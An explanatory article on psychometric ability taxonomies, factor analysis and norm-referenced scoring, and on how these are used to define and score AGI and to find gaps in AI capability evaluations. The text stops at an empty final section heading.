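# Human ability taxonomies and norm-referenced scoring in the evaluation of AI capabilities

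## What are ability taxonomies and norm-referenced scores, and how are they made?

An ability taxonomy is an organized list of mental abilities, usually with broad abilities such as reasoning or memory divided into narrower ones. A norm-referenced score, such as a percentile or an IQ, shows where a test-taker stands relative to a reference group of people. Psychologists developed both tools over the past century or so to describe differences between people, mostly for schools, clinics, armies and employers. Since 2025, several research groups have applied both to artificial intelligence, where a taxonomy can serve as a list of what to test and a human percentile can serve as the passing score.

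AI researchers mostly measure their systems with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, such as a few thousand exam questions or a few hundred software faults to repair. The result is usually the share of tasks that a system gets right. That share alone does not show which ability produced it or how high it would have to be to cause concern. Companies and legislators now need to know what level is concerning because they write capability thresholds, which are levels of AI capability that trigger a duty, such as protecting a model more closely against theft or delaying its release. Human ability is an obvious standard for setting these thresholds, but how well it works depends a good deal on how psychologists built the scales that measure it.

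### From correlations to factors

Researchers build an ability taxonomy from a table of correlations. They give many people many tests and calculate how closely the scores on each pair of tests rise and fall together. A correlation of 1 means a perfect positive linear relation, 0 means no linear relation, and a negative value means that people who do well on one test tend to do badly on the other. Negative correlations are rare between tests of human mental performance. For example, people who know many words also tend to be better than average at rotating shapes in their heads. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold.

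The English psychologist Charles Spearman published one of the first such tables in *General Intelligence* (1904), using data from 33 children at a preparatory school. Their standing in classics correlated at 0.83 with their standing in French and at 0.70 with mathematics. More surprisingly, among the 22 children who took music lessons, the ability to tell two musical tones apart correlated at 0.66 with classics and 0.45 with mathematics. The lowest correlation in the table was 0.40. Spearman concluded that when two mental activities are even slightly dissimilar, their correlation comes wholly from one common function, or group of functions, that each uses to some degree. Such a small sample is weak evidence for a general law of the mind, but hundreds of later studies have also found that all the correlations are positive.

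Factor analysis is the statistical method that turns such a table into a short list of unobserved variables, or factors. An invented example with four tests shows how:

| | Number series | Mental rotation | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mental rotation | | | 0.30 |

The simplest model explains all six numbers with a single factor:

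score = intercept + loading × ability + error

Each test has its own intercept, the score expected from a person of average ability, and its own loading, which is how steeply the score rises with ability. The error term covers everything else that affects the score, including luck and any skill that only this test needs. If the analyst puts ability and scores on a common scale, and the errors of different tests are unrelated, then under the model the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. The analyst can therefore calculate the loadings from the correlations in the table. For vocabulary, 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the loading, so the loading is 0.8. The same arithmetic gives 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for mental rotation and 0.5 for digit recall, and these four loadings reproduce all six correlations.

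A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that the factor accounts for. This share is 64% for vocabulary, 25% for digit recall, and about 44% on average. Real test batteries give similar averages. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* puts the usual share for the general factor, which covers most of what the tests have in common, at 40 to 60%.

Real correlation tables also don't fit one factor exactly. If a map-reading test with a loading of 0.6 is added, the model predicts a correlation of 0.36 with mental rotation. If the actual correlation is 0.60, the two spatial tests share something that the other tests lack, and the analyst adds a narrower factor for it. Spearman had already found such a case with Latin and French exercises. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to replace the general factor with several independent primary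 abilities, but these turned out to correlate as well. Later models therefore arrange the factors in a hierarchy, with the general factor at the top.

Kovacs and Conway (2016) point out in *Process Overlap Theory* that whenever every correlation in a table is positive, factor analysis can extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Finding such a factor therefore adds no information beyond the positive correlations. The factor's form also depends on which tests were used and who took them. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* makes this point about the choice of tasks and the size and uniformity of the sample.

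### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy

The leading taxonomy of human abilities is Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the ability to use what one has learned. John Horn extended the pair to eight or more broad abilities. John Carroll then re-analysed about 460 sets of test data for *Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) and arranged the results in three levels, or strata, with general ability at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the base.

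| Broad ability | What it covers | Examples of narrow abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Using knowledge and skills that a culture values | Word knowledge, general information |
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Solving new problems without a learned method | Induction, step-by-step deduction |
| Working memory (Gwm) | Holding material in mind and manipulating it | Memory span |
| Learning efficiency (Gl) | Storing new information | Associative memory |
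| Retrieval fluency (Gr) | Bringing stored ideas back quickly | Fluency of ideas |
| Visual processing (Gv) | Thinking with shapes and images | Visualisation |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Telling sounds apart and working with them | Coding of speech sounds |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Doing simple tasks fast under pressure | Perceptual speed |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Knowing and applying mathematics | Mathematical knowledge |
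| Reading and writing (Grw) | Handling written language | Decoding, reading comprehension |

Sources differ on how many abilities there are. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* gives a total of 17 broad abilities. Researchers treated learning efficiency and retrieval fluency as a single ability until new evidence led them to split it. Attention, a central topic of experimental psychology, is not a separate broad ability, and *How do we measure attention?* finds it spread across reasoning, working memory and speed.

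The name Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory suggests more agreement than there was. McGrew, who was involved, recounts in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (2023) that the test author Richard Woodcock negotiated the label with Horn and Carroll in 1999 so that two teams revising intelligence tests for the same publisher could talk to each other. Neither man meant it to merge their theories. Horn thought the general factor was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain, while Carroll believed in it but conceded that it might be "merely a mathematical artifact". McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories".

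In *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory*, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom (2019) argued that the Cattell-Horn-Carroll label joins two theories that conflict in substance and in statistical method. They also objected to the weight that test users give the broad abilities. After the general factor is accounted for, most of the broad abilities in a typical battery have too little reliable variance of their own to be interpreted separately. This is a problem for ability profiles, which rely on a test-taker's separate scores on each ability.

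Another complaint is that the evidence for CHC theory is circular, because the Woodcock-Johnson test developers built the tests on the theory and then used data from the same tests to confirm it. McGrew grants this for the early years but calls it moot today, and cites an analysis of six test batteries with more than 3,900 people that supported the CHC classification of all but one of 66 tests. This reply has some force, but McGrew also reports that CHC theory became the foundation of most major individual intelligence tests, and tests designed to a common plan will tend to produce results that fit it. CHC theory is much better supported as a well-ordered catalogue of what intelligence tests have measured in people than as a description of how the mind is organized.

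### Why human abilities correlate

Researchers have not settled what produces the general factor in people, and the competing explanations give different reasons for or against expecting the same structure in a machine.

The oldest explanation is that a common cause, which varies from one brain to the next, raises or lowers performance on every test. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares this to mediocre thermometers whose readings agree because the same temperature affects them all. Proposed causes include processing speed, working memory and brain size, but none is generally accepted. The integrity of the brain's white-matter tracts looks promising, but it explains only about 10% of the variance in the general factor, according to Kovacs and Conway. They add that brain damage can impair spatial ability but spare verbal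 ability, or the reverse, which would be odd if both relied on a single ability. A defender of the common-cause explanation can answer that the damage affects abilities lower in the hierarchy.

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a common cause. Suppose that the mind consists of many small, independent processes and that each test draws on a sample of them. Any two tests will then share some processes, so their scores will correlate even though no single process is general. In the version that Kovacs and Conway defend, the shared processes are mainly executive ones, which research on working memory has identified and which a wide range of tests require. IQ is then an index of several specific abilities, as Kovacs and Conway (2019) put it, and summarises those abilities without causing them. Opponents of overlap theories point to very narrow tests that load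 heavily on the general factor, and to clearly overlapping tests, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, that correlate only modestly.

Abilities may also strengthen one another as they grow. A child with more words can follow harder reasoning, and better reasoning helps in working out new words. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), borrowed the mathematics from ecology, where clean water, plants and fish in a lake all support each other. In their model, called mutualism, ability i grows at the rate

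aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where xᵢ is its present level, aᵢ its speed of growth, Kᵢ the ceiling it would reach alone and Mᵢⱼ the help it gets from another ability j. Even when a person's ceilings are unrelated to each other, the grown abilities correlate positively across people. There is no general ability anywhere in the equations.

Test scores from a single occasion cannot decide between these accounts. Van der Maas and colleagues note that a mutualism model in which all abilities strengthen each other equally implies the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. Following people over time helps more. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, a study of 785 people aged 14 to 25, those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning over about a year and a half, and those with better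 reasoning gained more in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. Some of the evidence is weaker, and *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* disputes a similar conclusion that Ren and colleagues drew in 2026 from 160 Chinese schoolchildren.

If a property of brains causes the human pattern, there is no particular reason to expect a computer program to share it. If overlap or mutual help causes it, a program might also show positive correlations, but how these group would depend on which processes its tasks share and how it learned, and need not match the CHC list. Factors also describe differences between test-takers. Kovacs and Conway observe that the last survivor of a meteor strike would still have mental abilities but no general factor. Similarly, extracting a factor from AI systems' total scores on a set of tests requires a population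 of systems, not just one.

### From a raw score to a percentile

An ability taxonomy lists what to measure but doesn't define what level of each ability counts as high. Test publishers establish this by norming, in which they give the test to a reference sample and report every later score by its place in that sample. They choose the sample to resemble a reference population in characteristics such as age, sex, region and schooling.

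For example, a person might answer 44 of 60 questions correctly on a test where the reference sample averaged 32, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread around the average) of 10.

- The z-score is the distance from the average in standard deviations: (44 − 32) ÷ 10 = 1.2.
- The percentile is the share of the reference population that scores lower. If the scores follow the bell-shaped normal curve, a z-score of 1.2 lies at about the 88th percentile.
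- The IQ scale sets the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, which gives 100 + 15 × 1.2 = 118.

These steps add no information about what the person can do. If the reference population were university students with an average of 40 and the same spread, the same 44 answers would yield a z-score of 0.4, the 66th percentile and an IQ-style score of 106.

The passage of time has a similar effect. Kovacs and Conway report that during the twentieth century people gained as much as 15 IQ points per generation on some reasoning tests, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. Old norms will therefore inflate the scores of today's test-takers, by different amounts for different abilities.

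Norms are also weakest at the extremes. In a sample of 2,000 people, only two or three should score more than three standard deviations above the average, so any claim about scores higher than theirs depends on the assumed shape of the curve. The test in the example has a maximum of 60 correct answers, which corresponds to an IQ of 142, so two people who reach it get the same score however much their abilities differ.

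### Rank in class and the driving test

Norm-referenced scoring is suitable when people compete for a limited number of places. A pupil who ranks third in a class of thirty has done better than 27 others, but a parent cannot learn from the rank whether the pupil can solve a quadratic equation. If the whole class improves by the same amount, the ranks do not change.

A driving test, by contrast, checks whether candidates can do certain things, such as stop in time and give way at a junction, so all of them may pass, or none. The American psychologist Robert Glaser drew this distinction in 1963 and called scores like the driving test's criterion-referenced. The difference lies in how people interpret a score, so one test can support both interpretations. A score of 44 out of 60 also indicates how much of a defined body of tasks someone can do, provided that the questions sample those tasks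 fairly. Criterion-referenced scoring still requires human judgment, because someone has to decide how many faults a learner driver may make, and probably does so with ordinary drivers in mind.

### Whether the test measures the ability

Both readings assume that the test measures what it is named for. Psychologists treat this assumption as a question of construct validity, a concept that Cronbach and Meehl worked out in detail in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Some tests don't need a construct. For example, an employer who finds that a block puzzle predicts good work on the assembly line need not care what the puzzle measures. Construct validity becomes important when no outside criterion or agreed set of tasks fully defines the quality being tested, as is usually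 the case with reasoning or intelligence.

The evidence then has to come from many sources. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also rise with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how much electric shocks impair clear thinking, but are unrelated to career aims, anxiety is the better interpretation. A theory of anxiety has to predict which correlations are absent as well as which are present. This process can even lead psychologists to trust a test over the standard they first judged it by. They first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but fifty years later they trusted the scale more than the teachers.

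Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) widened the idea of validity, treating it as a property of how people interpret a score and the actions they base on it, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Messick wrote that a test can fail by covering too little of the construct, as when a writing test asks only about spelling, or by measuring something outside it, as when the wording of a mathematics problem is hard for weak readers to understand.

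Much of modern testing joins ability and difficulty in a single formula. In the simplest version, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 12% when it is two units below. Models of this kind are part of item response theory. They place people and questions on one scale, so a person's position can be used to predict which questions that person will probably get right. The formula holds only if a question is equally hard for everyone of the same ability. This condition is close to what psychologists call measurement invariance, and it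 can fail between two groups of people, let alone between people and machines. The scale's zero point is arbitrary because the predicted chances depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. Test makers often set zero at the average of a reference population.

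## How does a test plan based on CHC theory score an AI system?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turns the CHC list into a test plan for machines. Its aim is to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term used so loosely that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once tied it to a profit of $100 billion. The paper defines AGI as a system whose range and level of mental skill at least equal those of a well-educated adult. A grader scores how close a system comes on a scale from 0 to 100%. McGrew, the CHC theorist, is one of the paper's 33 authors.

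### Ten abilities at 10% each

The plan covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total. It divides each ability into narrower parts with their own weights. The last two columns give the points that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned.

| Broad ability | Parts and their weights in % | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
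| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, combinations of these 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, gist 3, verbatim 3 | 0 | 0 |
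| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding false answers 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, music 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Ten tests of 1 each, such as reading, reaction time and moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten abilities closely follow the CHC broad abilities, except that they leave out those that need a body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares them with an older CHC list of 16, which also includes smell, touch and bodily coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues added a few skills that intelligence tests rarely cover. One sample task is to generate a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which few well-educated adults could do. The researchers admit that making images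 is a direct computation for a machine and often requires tools for a person, but they count it as a sign that a system can turn abstract ideas into pictures.

The test plan weights all the abilities equally. Fluid reasoning predicts people's performance on many other tasks, but it gets no more weight than hearing or speed, on the grounds that it may not do the same in AI systems.

A grader awards the points in small steps, mostly of 1 or 2%. Verbatim memory, for example, is worth 3% and has three tests of 1% each:

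- For sequence recall, the system sees something short, such as a phone number or a limerick, and must reproduce it after 48 hours' worth of other experience.
- For set recall, it sees 10 to 20 words and must name them after the same delay. At least 90% of the words it names must have been on the list, and it must name at least 90% of the list.
- For design recall, it must redraw something like a labelled circuit diagram with no substantial discrepancies.

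On a 20-word list, a system that named 18 correct words and two wrong ones would pass, but a third wrong word would make it fail, because only 86% of the words it named would be right. The grader must run these tests in a new session with external tools switched off, so that the system cannot look back at the material. Most people who saw 20 words once would probably fail the test two days later.

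The other pass marks follow different rules. For arithmetic, a score above 95% on a public set of word problems is enough, provided the grader has checked that the system did not memorise them. For theory of mind, the system must reach the human level on two benchmarks (87.5% and 85.4%), but doing so is not conclusive. To earn the 2% for visual reasoning, it must score more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. Science is more lenient, since top grades in two of physics, chemistry and biology earn full marks. For many other tasks, the grader has only a description and some sample questions to judge by.

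### Where GPT-5 gained and where it stayed at zero

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics and handling longer texts.

Because of the pass marks, some progress does not change the score. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports results on part of SPACE, one of the five benchmarks for visual reasoning. GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4, scored 43.8%, GPT-5 scored 70.8% and people averaged 88.9%. The gain of 27 percentage points earned no credit because GPT-5 was still below the pass mark of 80%.

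A single weakness can also lower a model's score in several places. Half of the induction points come from Raven's matrices, picture puzzles in which people find the rule behind a grid of shapes, and half come from the same kind of puzzle described in words. Khoja, who is also an author of the definition, and Hiscott write that top models scored 15 to 40 points higher on the verbal version, and that models did much worse on another set of visual puzzles when an engineer enlarged the images without changing the logic. GPT-5 therefore lost reasoning points partly because of weak visual perception, which had already lowered its scores for visual processing, working memory and speed.

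The score for long-term memory storage is zero because a language model of this kind does not change after training, so it keeps nothing from one session to the next. Users compensate by putting whole documents or codebases into the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they become too expensive and unreliable when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

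In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, which newer models have overtaken, so the 57% measures 2025 technology. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps and thought that only memory storage needed a breakthrough, on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja put the chance of a public model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. In a later note on their essay, Khoja wrote that the latest models had strengthened this forecast.

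AI systems have made progress on memory, but it is unclear whether this would earn them any points. *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes LongMemEval, a benchmark that plants facts in a series of chat sessions and asks about them later, and reports published results of 68 to 85% for memory systems. Many of these systems keep notes outside the model and fetch the relevant ones to answer questions. A strict grader could treat this store as an external tool and leave the score at zero, since Hendrycks and colleagues see fetching facts from a database as a workaround and suggest updating the model's own weights instead. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by contrast, counts how well a system keeps track of information over time, however it stores it.

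I find the second rule easier to defend for a product that people will use as a whole, notes included.

The first suits a study of the model alone. Hendrycks and colleagues do not apply it throughout, because they leave search tools on for questions about current affairs.

### A mastery score with borrowed human cut-offs

In Glaser's terms, GPT-5's total is criterion-referenced, like the result of a driving test. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% stands for a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is much more than a college degree implies. The total does not show how GPT-5 ranks among people, because no reference sample took the whole battery and the published table has no row for a human.

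Individual tests are scored against human norms, but the thresholds differ. A system earns a speed point by matching the average well-educated adult. For science it needs the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, optional college-level tests that American pupils take in high school. That grade often corresponds to about the 80th percentile or better among those who take them. On each version of Raven's matrices, a system gets nothing below the 50th percentile, 1% from there to the 90th, and 2% above that. An adult who was average at everything would therefore get full marks for reaction time and half marks for induction. So a total of 57% is not a percentile, and it doesn't mean that a system is 57% of the way to an ordinary person's abilities.

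The psychological research behind CHC theory draws on a century of data on people. That data is relevant to the choice of the ten headings, but it doesn't justify a pass mark of 80% or giving hearing as much weight as reasoning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which was developed independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, weight them and certify a result. It also points out that the definition leaves open whether an ability counts if a system shows it only when prompted.

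Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many possible configurations, that their examples are in English and some are centred on the United States, and that their knowledge tests cover only selected subjects. They expect graders to differ and invite people to publish their own estimates. Their most serious warning is that a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on memory storage, and still be badly impaired. They therefore recommend publishing the whole ability profile next to the total.

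### Whether strengths may offset weaknesses

The total is an arithmetic mean, so ten extra points in mathematics make up for ten missing points in memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues also compare the mind to an engine whose weakest part limits its power, which suggests a stricter rule than averaging.

Two other averages penalise uneven profiles. For a system with scores of 90 and 10 on two abilities, the three rules give:

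- arithmetic mean: (90 + 10) ÷ 2 = 50
- geometric mean: √(90 × 10) = 30
- harmonic mean: 2 ÷ (1/90 + 1/10) = 18

A system with 50 on both abilities gets 50 under every rule.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats all three as cases of one formula, the generalized mean of n scores s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

M(p) is the arithmetic mean of the scores when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the lowest single score as p goes to negative infinity. Fourati averages M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1 by dividing the area under its curve by the curve's width. If all the scores are equal, the curve is flat and the result equals the arithmetic mean. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%. Fourati used an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%.

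The difficulty is the zero. GPT-5's profile, with each ability rescaled to 100, is 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30. A geometric mean multiplies these numbers together, so one zero wipes out the other nine, and a harmonic mean would divide by zero. Fourati therefore replaces any score below a small floor with the floor itself, set at one millionth of the full score, or 0.0001%. For the published profile, the choice of floor has these effects:

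| Averaging rule | No floor | Floor of 0.0001% | Floor of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 15 | 39 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0.001 | 9 |
| Area under the curve | 22 | 23 | 36 |

Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence that a test can detect. But no memory test with a few dozen questions could distinguish 0.0001% from 1%, and raising the floor from the first to the second raises the geometric mean from 15 to 39. The area under the curve changes less, but it still rises by more than half. It also depends on the range of p. With Fourati's floor, the area would be about 45 if p ran only from 0 to 1.

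The stricter averages also depend on how finely the taxonomy divides an ability. Older versions of CHC theory treated memory storage and retrieval as one factor. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, GPT-5's scores of 0 and 40 would have become a single 20, and the geometric mean of the nine remaining abilities would have been 54 without a floor. The arithmetic mean would have risen only from 57 to 61. Fourati's calculations within each ability are also sensitive to how finely it is divided. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning drops to 19 under a weighted geometric mean because it scored zero on adaptation, a card-sorting test worth one point in a hundred. Fourati takes this as a sign that the original scores are inflated, but it could equally be because almost any profile scores much lower once the list is long enough to contain a zero.

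Fourati gives two arguments for the stricter measure. The first is that its scores are close to results on reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 24% on the measure, and two versions of it scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of hard visual puzzles. GPT-4 scores 7% on the measure and 6% on a different benchmark. This closeness means little because the percentages come from unrelated sets of tasks, and with a floor of 1%, GPT-5's score would no longer have been close. The second argument is that people's abilities correlate, which Fourati takes as a sign that they reinforce one another. But a common cause or overlapping processes would produce the same correlations, and none of these explanations implies that a machine's weakest ability limits all the others.

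Whether a weakness limits a system depends on the work. A system translating a letter doesn't need to remember it afterward, but a research assistant on a six-month project has to remember what failed in the second week. An evaluator who knows the intended use can set a minimum for each ability it requires, and so doesn't need a general rule for how much strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another.

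The choice of average also doesn't change the definition of AGI. No ability can score above 100, so each of these means reaches 100 only when all ten abilities do. At that threshold, the averaging rule affects only how far an unfinished system appears to be from AGI. With a lower threshold, such as the 95% in Khoja's forecast, the rule can also affect whether a system qualifies. A system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 60 on memory storage would pass with an arithmetic mean of 96%.

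### Whether a missing ability rules out general intelligence

Under the definition, a system that lacks even one ability is not AGI. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) reject that standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, and conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson explains their argument in an article for the University of California San Diego, where all four academics work.

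They hold that general intelligence requires breadth across domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. It does not require perfection or mastery of every cognitive task, since no person has either. Nor does a system have to work like a human brain or surpass human beings. They weigh the evidence in tiers, as they think we do with people. The first tier is adequate conversation, and the second is expert work such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving. Johnson reports that leading models have reached both. The third tier, revolutionary scientific discovery, is not required because hardly any human being reaches it.

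On this view, a missing ability counts against a machine only if it would count against a person. Chen and colleagues use the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech and whose intelligence nobody doubted. The example is about movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out, but the same reasoning applies to abilities they include. A deaf adult would lose most of the 10% for auditory processing and some of the points for working memory, but would be no less generally intelligent. The ten-part list is therefore too strict as a test of whether someone has general intelligence at all.

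Memory storage is a harder case. Henry Molaison, an American patient who could form almost no lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, scored 112 on an IQ test two years later. His case supports Chen and colleagues, because few people would say he had lost general intelligence. But he also needed care for the rest of his life, the sort of impairment Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind when they warn about a high total score with no memory. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues object that industry leaders demand instant learning of machines, which nobody requires of an individual person. Remembering a name two days later is a much smaller demand, which nearly every adult meets.

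The argument from human imperfection also has a gap, because the fact that each person lacks some abilities does not imply that a system may lack any given ability, or several at once. Chen and colleagues' tiers rely heavily on conversation, examinations and problem solving, where GPT-5 earned most of its points, so their evidence is good for those abilities but weak for the others.

Part of the disagreement is over words. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were the same. A system can have general intelligence in the sense that individual people have it and still fall short of a well-educated adult on several of the ten abilities, so both groups could be right about the same model. Their answers also give an evaluator different information. If a developer gave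 a model reliable long-term memory, its score under Hendrycks and colleagues' plan could rise by up to ten points, while Chen and colleagues' verdict would not change.

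## Do lists of human abilities show what AI evaluations leave untested?

Evaluators noticed GPT-5's zero for memory storage because CHC theory has a heading for it. A laboratory that ran only mathematics and coding benchmarks would have had no reason to check what the system remembered two days later. Evaluators can use any ability taxonomy this way, by sorting existing tests under its headings and looking for headings with few or no good tests. The gaps they find depend on the list they start from, and researchers have made such lists from different materials.

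### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published in March 2026 by Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, lists ten "faculties". Eight are building blocks, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several of the others.

| Faculty | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Counting objects, following speech |
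| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Writing code, moving a pointer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Learning by watching, learning from rewards |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Facts, past events, remembering a planned errand |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy |
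| Metacognition | Knowing and monitoring one's own thinking | Judging one's confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Planning, holding back a habitual response |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions within a domain | Solving novel puzzles, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition | Interpreting and responding to others | Theory of mind, negotiation |

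CHC theory rests on factor analysis, but Burnell and colleagues drew on cognitive science more broadly, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Such evidence can separate abilities that factor analysis would group together. For example, they separate low-level vision, such as detecting an edge, from high-level vision, such as recognising an object, because there is evidence that a person can have one without the other. In healthy people, the two might still correlate well enough for a factor analyst to treat them as one ability. A machine could easily have only one of them, so evidence from patients is arguably the better guide for an evaluator. But it provides no rule for when to stop dividing abilities, whereas factor analysts have statistical criteria for how many factors to keep, although they disagree about which criteria to use.

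The faculties describe what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. To measure them, Burnell and colleagues want test tasks that meet five requirements:

- Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness.
- The test questions should be private, because a system that met the answers in training may succeed without the ability.
- An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.
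- Difficulty for people should vary, from tasks at the limit of human ability down to tasks that people find easy and machines find hard.
- Structure and format should vary too, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores, in people as well as machines.

Privacy makes independent auditing difficult because the owner of a test does not want the developer to see the questions, and the developer may not want to hand over an unreleased model. One possible solution is to run the test and the model inside a cryptographically secure environment, as in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The protocol's remaining stages compare each system with a sample of adults, which raises separate questions about human percentiles.

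### Lists made by experts and from jobs

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. Experts in AI, psychology and education wrote nine scales: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge with learning and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, and the fifth represents full human ability. The experts placed the systems of late 2024 at the second or third level on every scale. These ratings are now out of date, but the headings are still useful for comparison. Manipulation and robotic intelligence cover physical tasks, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out of their test plan. The OECD also has a scale for creativity. DeepMind has no heading for it because researchers disagree about how to define and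 measure it, but would test parts of it, such as the ability to switch between ways of thinking.

A list of abilities can also start from occupations. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database describes more than 900 occupations by the tasks workers perform and the abilities, skills and knowledge they need. Only 21 of its 52 abilities are cognitive. The rest are sensory or physical, such as night vision and finger dexterity, and are included because many jobs need them.

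In *Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (2021), Songül Tolan and colleagues used 14 abilities from the cognitive science literature to link 59 kinds of work task to 328 AI benchmarks. This let them estimate how far AI research might affect a task even if nobody had yet built an application for it. Research on the benchmarks concentrated on abilities for handling information and ideas, with much less on abilities for dealing with people. The data predate today's language models, so the findings are historical, but the study was an early use of an ability list to map what AI benchmarks cover.

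OpenAI's GDPval (2025) tests models on tasks from real occupations instead of a list of abilities. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from nine large sectors of the US economy, all with high total wages and mostly computer-based work. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and other professionals compared the models' work with human work without knowing which was which. In the first published results, the best model matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GDPval covers work more directly than any list of abilities does, but only work that can be specified in advance and delivered as a finished file.

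### Whether the gaps have narrowed since March 2026

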